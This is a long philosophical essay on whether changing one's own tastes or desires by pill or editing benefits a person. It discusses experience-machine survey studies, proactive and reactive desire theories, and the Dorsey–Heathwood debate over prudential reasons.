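Yudkowsky thinks that Peer might as well have gone further. Once someone can make table legs fascinating, he writes in *Complex Novelty*, they could just as well make themselves enjoy noughts and crosses, or lie on a pillow as a limbless, eyeless blob having orgasms. The underlying argument is that editing one's tastes ends up no different from wireheading. If a person can make any activity equally delightful, delight gives them no reason to choose one activity over another. The activity only triggers the delight, so they may as well drop the activity and produce the delight directly.

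The argument works against someone who wanted only enjoyment. As far as anyone can tell, Peer had no interest in table legs until his exoself picked them at random. Before that, he could have given no reason to spend years at a lathe if a steady current from an electrode would feel just as good. Afterward he has a reason, because he wants to make table legs and a current won't make any. But he has that want only because of the edit, so it can't have been his reason for making the edit.

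The woman who hates running is in a different position because she wanted a healthy heart before anyone mentioned a pill, and an electrode won't give her one. She wants the pleasure to get herself to run, so pleasure without running would defeat the purpose. The reason for changing a taste doesn't have to be practical. The student who wanted to love mathematics more than Skullgirls already admired mathematics, so delight without any mathematics would have been no use.

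Her position could change if, ten years later, someone invented a tablet that protects the heart as well as running does. Her taste for running is permanent, so it would outlast her original reason for acquiring it. Unless she had found something else in running that she values, such as the skill or the company, she would now run only because the earlier pill made her love it. If a doctor offered to replace that love with an equally strong one for carving table legs, she might struggle to say what she would lose.

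Even where the argument works, it shows only that the activity is optional. A hedonist can agree that Peer is no better off than the blob and hold that both have very good lives. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay was not horrified by the blob and thought an eternity of proving useless theorems sounded worse. To object to Peer's life on these grounds, Yudkowsky needs to show that the blob's life is poor.

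He also complains that Peer learns nothing from carving the 162,329th table leg that he didn't learn from the others. But that would be just as true if Peer had loved carpentry from birth, so the complaint is about the activity and has little to do with editing. Philosophers have usually argued against the blob by relying on the intuition behind Nozick's machine, that hardly anyone would choose a life of mere pleasant experience. Several researchers have tested whether that is true.

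### Do people refuse the machine?

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people who refuse the machine are mainly attached to the life they already have, real or not. In a 2010 study, he asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to say whether they would go back to reality. If people greatly prized reality, most should have said yes. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% wanted to go back when they were told nothing about their real life, 50% when they were told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and only 13% when they were told they were really in a maximum-security prison.

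De Brigard asked only 24 students each version, so the 13% is three people. That figure is also the least informative, since most people would accept a lot of illusion to stay out of prison. The Monaco result is harder to dismiss, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and wealthy. But they may have stayed to keep their relationships and familiar surroundings, which the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out they would lose by leaving the machine.

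De Brigard also had no comparison group answering Nozick's own question. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave that question to 79 students, and 66 (84%) chose reality. He then tried to remove the distortions. In his final version, he asked students what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself far more there. About 55% chose the machine, compared with just over 60% in an earlier run with slightly different wording.

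Relationships seem to matter a great deal. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked American adults online whether accepting a place in an experience machine would be best for them. Of 140 people, 42% said yes. In a second group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, 68% said yes.

In all of Weijers's versions, the machine offered a much more enjoyable life, so someone could value reality and still choose the machine because they valued pleasure more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, removed that difference by telling 81 people that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and 73 (90%) chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy severely criticizes the study because it did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain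 their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

A more serious difficulty is that Boris was equally happy either way, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters has a reason to choose it. Rowland's result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

In the experiment closest to an edited taste, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept a short version of Nozick's machine, while 53% would accept an "experience pill". The pill changes how people feel, perhaps as amphetamines or cocaine do, but not how they perceive the world. According to the encyclopedia, the two questions test different things, because people who take the pill stay in touch with reality and lose only the fit between their feelings and reality.

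That difference makes the pill result more relevant to self-edited tastes. Nearly half the people still refused, and some of them may have shared Kahane's worry about feelings without reasons. But more people might well accept the running pill, because it makes a single activity enjoyable, one the woman already has reason to do, while the experience pill lifts people's feelings in general.

Even if everyone refused the machine, a life inside it would not necessarily be worse for them. Nozick's supporters can claim at most that the value of reality best explains why people refuse. De Brigard instead suggests that people prefer whatever they are used to and, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds that they may dislike taking risks. Many people also fail to accept the terms of the story. In Weijers's test of Nozick's question, about a third of those who refused gave reasons it rules out, such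 as that the machine might break down. Philosophers are about as prone to this as anyone else. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found such failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39% of other people.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people's answers are judgments about trade-offs, not about which things are valuable. This would help explain why the figures vary so much. Someone who gives reality a little weight and happiness a lot would choose the real life in Rowland's version and the machine in the last of Weijers's. Such a person need not object to the running pill, which would make the woman happier without cutting her off from anything.

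The same attachment to the familiar may distort how people judge edits. Someone who finds the table-leg pill repellent can reverse the case, as De Brigard did. Suppose the woman has loved carving table legs since childhood, and someone offers her a pill that would painlessly replace that love with an equally strong love of something else. If she should refuse that pill too, then perhaps the only thing wrong with the first pill is that it changes her. Or perhaps she owes something to the desires she already has that she doesn't owe to desires she could acquire.

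## Does satisfying a newly made desire benefit a person?

Richard Arneson observes in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006) that, under desire theory, a person can improve their life either by changing the world to suit their desires or by changing their desires to suit the world.

Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would instantly remove all these attachments at no cost. Afterward he would want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Marriage and philosophy often disappoint people, whereas there is always something on television, so the pill would give him more satisfied desire over his lifetime than he would otherwise have. (The happy man who gives up everything to read all day is a later variation on this case.)

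John Rawls had made a related complaint in 1982, arguing that people who judged their lives only by overall satisfaction would have to think of themselves as "bare persons", ready to give up any conviction, loyalty or loved one whenever others promised more satisfaction.

Brian Barry replied in 1989 that Rawls was relying on one reading of desire theory, in which the aim is to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry found it more plausible that the aim is to satisfy the desires a person actually has. He drew an analogy with population ethics, where some philosophers follow Jan Narveson in being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Similarly, a desire theorist could be in favour of satisfying people's desires but neutral about giving them new ones.

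The philosopher Alexander Dietz has since named the two positions. On the proactive view, gaining a new, satisfied desire is itself a benefit. On the reactive view, a person benefits only from satisfying desires they already have. A proactive theorist will say the running pill benefits the woman even apart from her health, because it gives her a new desire that she can satisfy three times a week. A reactive theorist will count only the desires she had beforehand, such as wanting a healthy heart and wanting to like running. The table-leg pill satisfies no desire she had beforehand, except perhaps a general wish to enjoy herself.

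Dietz thinks the disagreement is fundamental. A proactive theorist treats satisfied desire much as a hedonist treats pleasure, as something people are better off having more of, whether or not they care about having more. But many people are drawn to desire theory because it lets each person's own concerns determine what is good for them, and the reactive view seems to fit that idea better.

### A hobby, a drug and a red tree

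Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, points out that introducing a friend to a harmless food or hobby she comes to love usually does her a favour. The proactive view explains this easily. A reactive theorist can answer that the friend already wanted to enjoy herself and has only found a new way to do so. That is plausible for most adults, and Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, thinks people probably have standing desires for things like pleasure and satisfaction.

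The same answer works less well for a newborn baby, who presumably has no desires about the decades ahead. A baby who dies seems to lose a great deal, and on a desire theory most of that loss must consist of desires it would have formed and satisfied. Dietz adds that a carefree teenager or a heartbroken lover may not care much about their long-term future either. It also seems bad for people to acquire desires they can't satisfy, such as a hopeless longing for a colleague. If acquiring a desire like that can harm someone, it would be odd if acquiring one that gets satisfied could never benefit them.

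The best-known case on the other side comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which will become very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. Parfit will keep her supplied, so she can satisfy the desire at once and spend the rest of the day as she always has. She would rather not be an addict, but that preference is weaker than her cravings. If we simply add up her satisfied desires and subtract the frustrated ones, Parfit has greatly improved her life, which he finds implausible.

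Christoph Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and give a woman a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. He asks whether we have really done her a favour.

Parfit's own answer to the drug case is to count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's preference not to be addicted is global, but her wish for this morning's dose is not, so on his view the drug makes her worse off. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, finds the distinction unclear, because this morning's injection is also a part of her life and she can consider it as a whole.

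Parfit's answer faces a further problem with self-edited tastes, because a pill could change someone's global preferences too. The answer works for his addict because she goes on regretting her addiction. But after taking his pill, Arneson might look back over his whole life and be glad that he swapped philosophy for television.

Heathwood denies that the drug case is a counterexample. In the 2019 paper he argues that only desires for things a person finds truly appealing count towards well-being. The addict may take her dose with no enthusiasm, like the man in Warren Quinn's example who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off. If so, she gains nothing, as Heathwood's theory implies. If instead the drug truly appeals to her and she goes on wanting it while she takes it, it is hard to see how she could fail to enjoy it. Parfit held that any experience people want while they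 are having it is pleasant. A harmless daily pleasure that never runs out is much like morning coffee, and Heathwood suspects that it sounds bad only because Parfit calls it an addiction.

She still wishes she didn't have the habit. Heathwood compares her to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left them with an aversion to innocent pleasures. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if they don't, they may as well enjoy the pleasures and put up with the aversion.

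Mariqueo-Russell describes a proposal by Daniel Pallies that could also explain why the drug does her no good. Pallies divides desires into attractions and aversions. On his view, getting something that attracts us makes us better off, but missing it doesn't make us worse off. Avoiding something we are averse to only spares us a harm. Since going without the drug would soon hurt, the addict's morning desire could be mainly an aversion to going without. Satisfying it would then leave her no better off than if she had never had the desire. Likewise, a pill that made the woman dread missing a run would benefit her only through its effects on her health, but one that made running attractive could also benefit her directly.

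Fehige's tree is harder to explain away. If the woman hears that the tree is red and is delighted, perhaps we have given her a small, odd pleasure. But suppose she lives in Norway and never finds out. On the standard desire theory she benefits anyway, because the tree only has to be red. That is hard to believe, but not really because the desire came from a pill. If she had wished for a red tree in Sydney all her life, it would be almost as hard to see how painting a tree she never sees had made her life better. Parfit raised this difficulty with the example of a stranger on a train who has a disease that is probably fatal. Parfit strongly hopes that the stranger will recover, and the stranger does, but Parfit never hears of it. Satisfying this desire doesn't seem to benefit Parfit, even though nobody altered it.

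The reactive view also has support beyond strange examples. Philosophers often say that our beliefs should fit the world, whereas the world should fit our desires. Someone who rearranged the world to match their beliefs would have many true beliefs, but would have missed the point of having beliefs. Coming to want whatever is available may similarly miss the point of desire. Connie Rosati makes a related argument that what is good for a person should suit her, whereas hypnosis and brain surgery change the person to suit the thing.

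On the proactive view, it also makes sense to choose desires because they are easy to satisfy. *The Desire Machine* compares acquiring a desire to go to Mars with acquiring one to take up woodworking. Woodworking seems the better choice, because hardly anyone gets to Mars. But desires for things that are already happening are even easier to satisfy, and someone who followed this reasoning to its conclusion would choose the operation that makes a person want whatever happens.

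### Counting satisfied desires

Suppose, in a case like Arneson's, that a person has three desires, of strengths 8, 6 and 4. Without intervention, they will satisfy the two stronger desires but not the weakest. A pill would make them abandon all three aims and give them a single new desire, of strength 12, which they would satisfy. Stronger desires count for more, and Heathwood notes that most desire theorists apply this to frustrated desires as well as satisfied ones. So we can add the strengths of the satisfied desires and subtract those of the frustrated ones.

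Without the pill, the total is 8 + 6 − 4 = 10. With it, a proactive theorist counts 12 for the new desire and recommends the pill. A reactive theorist counts only the original desires, and the pill frustrates all three, so the total is −8 − 6 − 4 = −18.

These totals differ so much because the two theorists disagree about whether the new desire counts and whether the old desires still count once the pill has erased them. The table separates these two questions. It also includes Fehige's antifrustrationism, the view that only frustrated desires count.

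| | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| New desire counts, erased desires don't (the proactive count above) | 10 | 12 |
| New desire and erased desires both count | 10 | −6 |
| Erased desires count, new desire doesn't (the reactive count above) | 10 | −18 |
| Neither counts | 10 | 0 |
| Antifrustrationism, erased desires don't count | −4 | 0 |
| Antifrustrationism, erased desires count | −4 | −18 |

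So a desire theorist can hold that satisfying new desires benefits a person and still reject this pill, as long as the erased desires count too. That seems right in Arneson's case. The worst thing about his pill is surely that he would leave Sam, and the television matters much less. The running pill doesn't take away any of the woman's other aims, so in her case we only need to ask whether the new desire counts.

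Erased desires can't all count, though. An accountant who wanted to be an astronaut when she was six has hardly suffered a lifelong frustration. Parfit noticed that only some desires depend on their own persistence. The accountant's childhood wish plausibly did, because it assumed that she would still want to go into space when she grew up. But Arneson presumably wants Sam to be happy and loved even if Arneson himself stops caring about it, much as Parfit hoped that the stranger would recover. A desire theorist could reasonably say that a desire still counts after it has gone only if it didn't depend on persisting.

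Even then, taking the pill would come out better if the new desire were strong enough. If the new desire in the example had a strength of 29, counting everything would give 29 − 18 = 11 with the pill, against 10 without it. Anyone who thinks that no amount of enjoyable television could make up for leaving Sam needs a stricter principle.

How long someone has had a desire may also matter. Mariqueo-Russell objects to theories that count only a desire's strength at the moment it is satisfied. These theories imply that a driver in a fit of road rage may benefit more from shouting at another motorist than from finishing a book they have wanted to write for years. Mariqueo-Russell's alternative uses the average strength of a desire over its lifetime and gives more weight to desires that last longer, although each extra stretch of time adds less than the one before.

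If the three original desires in the example are old enough to count for 50% more, the total without the pill rises from 10 to 15. The new desire scores only 12 while it is still new, so taking the pill would be worse for the person. But this difference shrinks over time as the new desire becomes long-standing too. The proposal would therefore count against changing one's tastes every week, but not much against what Peer does, because he keeps each obsession for decades.

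### Problems for the reactive view

The reactive view faces a problem once someone has acquired a new desire. Dietz imagines a woman who is hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the medieval French epic. Perhaps the hypnosis did her no good, but now that she wants the book, getting it does seem to benefit her.

Now suppose that a bystander learns about the hypnosis beforehand and can't prevent it. He orders the book so that it will arrive when she wants it. He seems to be helping her too, even though she has no interest in the book yet.

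A reactive theorist would struggle to deny either judgment. But if the new desire counts when she gets the book, it is hard to explain why it shouldn't count when we ask whether the hypnotist left her better off. Dietz considers the possible explanations and finds a serious problem with each.

Antifrustrationism holds that creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves a person no better off. *Antifrustrationism*, a short note from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, quotes Fehige: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." Peter Singer compares acquiring a desire to going into debt, and satisfying it only clears the debt. If a hypnotist makes a woman want a book, getting the book helps her, but she ends up no better off than she started. The view is extremely pessimistic. Fehige accepts its implication that even a life in which someone satisfied every desire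 would be no better for them than never having existed, and that a single frustrated desire would make it worse.

Antifrustrationism also protects people's existing desires poorly, and protecting them was much of the reactive view's appeal. If erased desires don't count, it favours the pill in the example by 0 to −4. It would equally favour a pill that erased all three desires and replaced them with nothing.

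A reactive theorist could instead ignore desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or a television advert. But the hypnotised woman seems to gain from getting the book even though hypnosis caused her desire. This approach would also still allow people to improve their lives by acquiring new desires with acceptable causes, which the reactive view denies. And it may not exclude the new taste created by the running pill, since the woman chooses the pill herself and for a good reason.

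Actualists judge every possible course of events by the desires the person actually has. Suppose the hypnotist makes the woman want the book and then gives it to her. To see whether the hypnosis helped, an actualist considers what would have happened if the hypnotist had given her the book without hypnotising her. She wouldn't have wanted it then, but the actualist judges both cases by her actual desires, which include wanting the book. On this view, she would have gained just as much without the hypnosis.

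Unfortunately, this means she would have benefited from a book that didn't interest her. Even more strangely, as Eden Lin points out, a person could count as well off in a life where they got nothing they wanted, as long as that life contained what they actually want now.

Actualism also gives unstable verdicts about large changes, because the verdict depends on which option the person chooses. Heathwood imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a new life in which the city, friends and career don't appeal to them at all. They could never see their old friends or family again, but a drug would gradually make them love the new life and stop missing the old one. Their present life is fine, but the new one would satisfy far more of the desires they would have in it. If they refuse, they keep their old desires, and an actualist will say that the new life would have been worse. If they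 accept, their actual desires will be the new ones, and an actualist will say that the new life is better.

Heathwood avoids this by judging each life by the desires the person would have while living it. He accepts that the brand-new life would therefore be better for him. He also says he wouldn't take it and doesn't think refusing would be irrational, though he leaves open why it wouldn't be. He could have reasons other than self-interest, such as loyalty to the people he would leave. But many people who refused would probably say they were protecting their own lives from ruin, and Heathwood has to say they are mistaken.

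Counting only the desires a person has now would explain why the hypnosis doesn't seem to benefit the woman beforehand, while the book does benefit her afterward. But it would also mean that a young man who doesn't care about his old age gains nothing by saving for it, and that the bystander who orders the book in advance gets no credit. Self-sacrifice also becomes hard to explain. In one of Heathwood's examples, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto herself to save five others. She wants this most at that moment, so if only present desires count, dying appears to be the best thing for her. It obviously isn't, and a desire theorist can explain why by counting all the desires she would have satisfied if she had lived.

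Some desire theorists count only desires that a person would endorse after careful, well-informed reflection. Dietz argues that this doesn't help, because the result depends on whether the person reflects before or after the change. Before the hypnosis, the woman may well not endorse a passion for medieval poetry. Afterward, she might think hard about her new passion and be delighted with it. If only her present self's reflection matters, the theory again ignores her future desires.

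The most promising formulation Dietz finds makes well-being depend on who is assessing it and when. From a given person's point of view at a given time, a desire counts only if its existence doesn't depend on what that person does then. When the hypnotist is deciding whether to create the desire, he can't count satisfying it as a benefit. The bystander can, because the desire will exist whatever the bystander does. The hypnotist can also count it once the desire exists.

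This view gives the right answers about the book, but only by making how good a life is depend on whose point of view we take. The bystander should regard the hypnosis as a benefit, but the hypnotist should not. If the woman has no control over it, she should also regard it as a benefit, even before it happens. That is odd for a view meant to respect people's existing concerns.

When people edit their own tastes, the disagreement is within a single person. While the woman is deciding whether to take the running pill, her future love of running doesn't count. But a day after taking it, she can correctly say that acquiring this love was good for her. In Arneson's pill example, the rule also leaves unclear whether his love of Sam counts, because that love already exists but his choice determines whether it survives.

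Finally, a reactive theorist could give up the claim about well-being and keep only one about reasons. Dale Dorsey does roughly this by separating prudential reasons from well-being and holding that these reasons favour what a person wants independently of the choice they are making. In his version of Arneson's case, a man can pursue his dream of Olympic-quality sporting achievement, with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him content with minimal competence at shuffleboard. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be a terrible tragedy even if it made the man better off. Dietz replies that anyone who finds this tragic probably also thinks the pill would make him worse off. If so, the case doesn't show that prudential reasons can favour something other than what is best for a person.

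Dietz allows that the man may have reasons unrelated to his well-being, such as a reason to be true to himself. But if the benefit were large enough, it would outweigh those reasons and he ought to take the pill. People who reject the shuffleboard pill may not think that more contentment would change anything.

### Respecting the desires people already have

In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, Michael St. Jules defends a stricter principle of this kind, the preference-affecting view. If Arneson would prefer to keep his attachments, the pill is worse for him because it frustrates them, and the satisfaction of his new desires can't make up for that just by being large enough. The view rests on the Platinum Rule, that we should treat others as they would have us treat them. If we forced the pill on Arneson, his later self might thank us, but we would not be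 treating him as he wanted at the time.

The Arneson who loves television will exist only if he takes the pill. If he refuses, as St. Jules points out, nobody will ever have the desires that a critic could call him short-sighted for neglecting. By contrast, a child who refuses to brush her teeth does neglect a future self, because she will grow up whether or not she brushes, and as an adult she will have toothache.

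This is a good reply, but it also applies to cases where it shouldn't. Someone who refuses to try a hobby she would have loved never forms the desires it would have satisfied, so by the same reasoning she neglects nothing. To say that she is missing out, a preference-affecting theorist must appeal to something she already wants, such as more enjoyment. People usually have such a desire, but the heartbroken lover who has stopped wanting anything from the future does not.

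Another critic might accept that the pill would be better for Arneson but say that forcing it on him is wrong because it is wrong to manipulate people. St. Jules finds it strange to have a rule that would stop us from doing what is best for him. Perhaps his well-being before and after such a large change can't be compared, but then nobody would have a reason to prevent the change for his sake. St. Jules quotes Arneson's remark that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. That seems far too indifferent, since the friend has lost interest in everyone he loved.

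The view has several versions. Presentists count only desires that already exist, and necessitarians count only those that will exist whatever the person chooses. St. Jules, who favours neither version, thinks that desires whose existence depends on the choice should matter in some way, but never as a reason to create them.

A more moderate version would let new desires justify giving up old attachments only if the gain were large enough. In the worked example, the pill comes out only 2 points ahead on the proactive count, so a threshold of 5 would rule it out. This would explain why most people won't abandon a marriage for a slightly more satisfying life but might understand someone who left a miserable one. St. Jules rejects the moderate version because enough new satisfaction could still override what a person cares about now. But it fits the hobby case better than the strict view, because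 a new hobby rarely requires giving up much.

The question may matter in practice even though nobody can make such pills. St. Jules thinks it reasonably likely that people will one day be able to reprogram conscious artificial minds, including simulated people like Peer.

The strict view can also support some self-editing. A reader commenting on the essay asks why people may change their own preferences through practice when others may not do it for them. St. Jules answers that people who practise usually want to change, so the change serves a desire they already have. By this standard, the running pill is in the woman's interest, and Peer's general wish for new obsessions also counts in favour of his edits.

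Suppose, though, that Arneson has taken his pill and spent ten contented years in front of the television. He now wants to stay as he is, so under the Platinum Rule his old friends should leave him alone. St. Jules mentions that a second pill could restore Arneson's love of Sam, his friends and philosophy, and that he might then conclude that taking the first was a mistake.

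## Should the present self or the future self judge the change?

Arneson thinks the pill that replaces his taste for philosophy with a taste for television would ruin his life. Ten years after taking it, he is glad he did. Any change to what a person values can make their earlier and later judgments conflict in this way, and someone deciding whether to make the change needs to know which judgment to act on.

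Dale Dorsey considers a less extreme case. Faith is a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She has the skill and training, and only one set of tests remains. Instead of sitting the tests, she could take a pill that would permanently change her values so that she preferred to remain an Air Force pilot. She would then value being a pilot as much as she would have valued being an astronaut. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but he holds that, as far as her own interests go, she ought to become an astronaut and has no reason to take the pill.

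Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, accepts that changing one's preferences is usually hard and that this is a good reason to be wary of trying. But Faith's pill is certain to work, so the risk of failure shouldn't be why taking it seems a bad idea. It also doesn't help to count only the preferences she would have if fully informed and rational, because we can suppose the pill would change those too.

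### Dorsey's argument

On what Heathwood calls the standard view, the more good an act would bring a person, the more prudential reason they have to do it. If both of Faith's futures are equally good for her, she has equal reason to choose either. Dorsey avoids this conclusion with three premises:

1. What is good for Faith is being an astronaut. It is good for her because she wants it, but the good is the thing she wants, not the combination of wanting it and getting it.
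2. Her reasons come from particular goods like this one, not from her "welfare score", the total amount of well-being her life would contain.
3. An act cannot create the fact that justifies it. If something counts in favour of taking the pill, it must do so whether or not she takes it.

If the good were the combination of wanting something and getting it, the pill would produce that combination as surely as the tests would. On Dorsey's version, the goods are more like items on a list, which he calls a prudential ordering. It ranks the things that would benefit a person at a given time by the size of the benefit. For a desire theorist, the list contains whatever the person wants, with what they want most at the top. Being an astronaut is high on Faith's list, and we can assume that being a pilot isn't on it. The pill would change what is on her list without getting her anything already on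 it.

In support of the second premise, Dorsey says that a welfare score is just a number and that having a particular score has no value in itself. Heathwood agrees, but thinks this does little to help the argument. He also believes that reasons come from goods rather than scores. But if Faith took the pill, being a pilot would be one of her goods, so she could still have as much reason to take it as to sit the tests.

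Heathwood adds that someone who bases reasons on scores can also reach Dorsey's verdict. Henry Sidgwick described the view that a person's future good is what they would want now if they foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of their options. Faith now wants to be an astronaut, so on that view the astronaut's life is better for her.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Dorsey thinks that what a person wanted in the past and will want in the future matters as much as what they want now. Suppose Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for ten years and has forty years ahead of her. If she sits the tests, she will have wanted to be an astronaut for fifty years and will never have wanted to be a pilot. If she takes the pill, she will have wanted to be an astronaut for ten years and a pilot for forty. Without the third premise, she could look back on either choice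 and correctly say that she'd had most reason to make it.

That would not help her while she was deciding. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, makes a similar complaint about actualism, whose verdicts also depend on what the person chooses. She would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what she ought to do, and by then she would have nothing left to deliberate about.

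The third premise removes this circularity. Faith will want to be a pilot only if she takes the pill, so being a pilot can't count in favour of taking it. Dorsey calls taking the pill itself "aprudent", meaning that Faith's own interests give her no reason for or against it. Her mistake would be passing up the chance to become an astronaut.

The same reasoning has a harsher result for the man offered the shuffleboard pill. He will go on wanting Olympic success unless he changes himself, so he has reason to pursue it and no reason to take the pill, even if the pill would give him a higher welfare score. Dorsey therefore accepts that prudence can favour a life that is worse for the person living it. Many people would reply that a reason to choose the worse life can't be a prudential one.

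Yu objects that people clearly sometimes have prudential reasons to change what they want. For example, a man may badly want to be taller and be unable to do anything about it. If he could come to want to be the height he is, he would have a satisfied desire instead of a lifelong frustration. On Dorsey's view, that gives him no reason to change what he wants.

In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey considers a milder example, suggested to him by the philosopher David Sobel. Someone has an unachievable preference that is only a whim, and could take a pill that replaced it with an achievable one. One of Dorsey's several replies is that welfare scores might provide very weak reasons after all, and that these could be decisive when little is at stake. Another is that if a person doesn't care whether they satisfy a preference or take a pill to replace it, the preference doesn't really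 express their values, so satisfying it may not affect their well-being. He needs both replies to answer Heathwood's cases.

### Thinking longer, painting a house and curing depression

Heathwood grants that Dorsey's answer may be more intuitive, but thinks the opposite answer is easier to defend. He gives three cases against Dorsey. Dorsey has published *Response to Heathwood and Bradley* (2024), and his earlier article suggests how he could answer each case.

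In Heathwood's first case, Faith would come to prefer being a pilot without taking a pill, just by thinking about her decision for a little longer, and she would then choose to remain one. She will want to be a pilot only if she goes on thinking, so by Dorsey's third premise, being a pilot can't count in favour of thinking longer. She would therefore have more reason to become an astronaut at once. That seems wrong, and most people would regard taking time over a big decision as prudent.

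Dorsey could reply that more thought might reveal what Faith wanted all along. In that case, being a pilot would already be good for her, whether or not she went on thinking. To rule this out, Heathwood stipulates that she has all the relevant information and can fully imagine both lives. A little more reflection would make being a pilot appeal to her in a way it hadn't before.

This stipulation is hard to keep in mind. When a job suddenly appeals to someone after further thought, we naturally assume that they hadn't fully imagined it before. If we instead picture the extra thinking as replacing Faith's ambition without teaching her anything, it seems more like the pill. The case counts against the third premise, but it is probably convincing partly because we assume that thinking is a way of finding things out.

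Heathwood's next case removes features of Faith's story, besides the worrying pill, that could mislead us. He points out that Faith has long wanted to be an astronaut, and that being an astronaut seems a greater achievement than being a pilot. A purely subjective theory of well-being can't give any weight to that difference in achievement.

Riesen has to paint his new house white or grey. The paints cost the same and last equally well, and he has never cared about the colour of houses before. He has imagined both vividly and prefers white, but if he thought for longer he would come to prefer grey. He would lose nothing by thinking longer, and he will be glad of whichever colour he chooses. Dorsey's third premise implies that Riesen has more reason to choose white immediately. Heathwood is surely right that it doesn't matter what Riesen does.

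Dorsey could use his reply about whims here. Riesen wouldn't mind coming to prefer grey, so his preference for white doesn't express his values, and he loses nothing by changing it. But this reply makes Dorsey's theory much narrower, since it now protects only the desires that people would mind losing, such as Faith's ambition. That excludes many ordinary tastes. The woman who hates running, for example, would be delighted to lose her aversion.

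The last case challenges Dorsey's view more strongly. Steven has severe depression. Drug C and Drug W would each cure him completely and permanently, but Drug C would make him prefer cold weather and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold, and will stay there for the rest of his life. Because of his depression, he doesn't care about the weather now, or even about whether he will later live in a climate he likes.

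Steven should obviously take Drug C. But he will like living in the cold only if he takes it, so by the third premise, living in the cold can't count in favour of taking the drug. The case is also a problem for the second premise, since the only relevant difference between the drugs is how well off he will be afterward.

Dorsey allows that prudential reasons may be indeterminate if there is no fact about what a person will want independent of the choice they are making. Indeterminacy doesn't fit Steven's case, because his choice is easy. It would be better to say that welfare scores provide weak reasons, which are enough to decide his choice because nothing else favours either drug.

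Dorsey could also point out that Steven will presumably want to be comfortable once he is cured. He will have that desire whichever drug he takes, so it can count now, and only Drug C will satisfy it. Heathwood's description allows for this, because it covers only what Steven cares about while he is depressed.

But either answer weakens Dorsey's position on the shuffleboard pill. If welfare scores provide even weak reasons, the man has some reason to take the pill, because it would make him better off. If he will want to be content whatever he does, that also gives him a reason to take it. Dorsey could still say that the man has more reason to keep training, but not that he has no reason to take the pill. This weaker claim is easier to believe than the original, and it still gives people's existing ambitions special importance.

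Heathwood concludes that Faith has as much prudential reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut. If so, she could decide by tossing a coin without going against her own interests, even after years of wanting to go into space. That is hard to accept, even if each step of the argument is reasonable.

### What else does Faith want?

Yu tries to explain, without separating prudence from well-being, why Faith should refuse the pill. Like the woman offered the running pill, Faith may have hidden desires to keep her central ambitions and to avoid artificial changes to her mind. Yu adds that Faith probably wants a meaningful life.

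Yu adopts Kauppinen's account of meaning, on which a life is meaningful if the person can fittingly be proud of it and others can fittingly admire it. It is a coherent life in which someone sets goals, works towards them and succeeds. If Faith takes the pill, she will have worked for years towards a goal and given it up at the last minute for no apparent reason.

Yu illustrates the proposal with numbers. Suppose Faith's desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep that ambition has a strength of 3. If she becomes an astronaut, she satisfies both, for a total of 8. If she takes the pill, she satisfies a new desire of strength 5 but frustrates her desire to keep the old one, for a total of 5 − 3 = 2.

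A critic could change the example so that the pill also gives Faith a "counter-desire", a desire of strength 3 to be rid of her old ambition. The total with the pill is then 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. The two options are equal only if the counter-desire is twice as strong as the desire it opposes, since 5 − 3 + 6 = 8. Yu accepts that Faith's interests would then favour neither option. Faith might still have other reasons to become an astronaut, such as taking her existing commitments seriously out of self-respect.

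If the counter-desire were any stronger, taking the pill would be better for Faith, so a manufacturer could make the pill good for her by making her glad enough to have taken it. Yu's totals also leave out Faith's ambition to be an astronaut once the pill has erased it. A desire theorist who counts such erased desires would subtract another 5, giving −3 for the original pill. Faith would then do better to refuse the pill even if she had no hidden desires.

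Still, hidden desires explain a good deal about these cases. Few people object to changing their minds by thinking, but many would object to doing it with a pill. In Yu's example, a small child wants chocolate ice cream and can get it, but she could also replace that desire with an equally strong one for vanilla and get that. She has no hidden desires about this, and it doesn't seem to matter which she does. Riesen is in much the same position.

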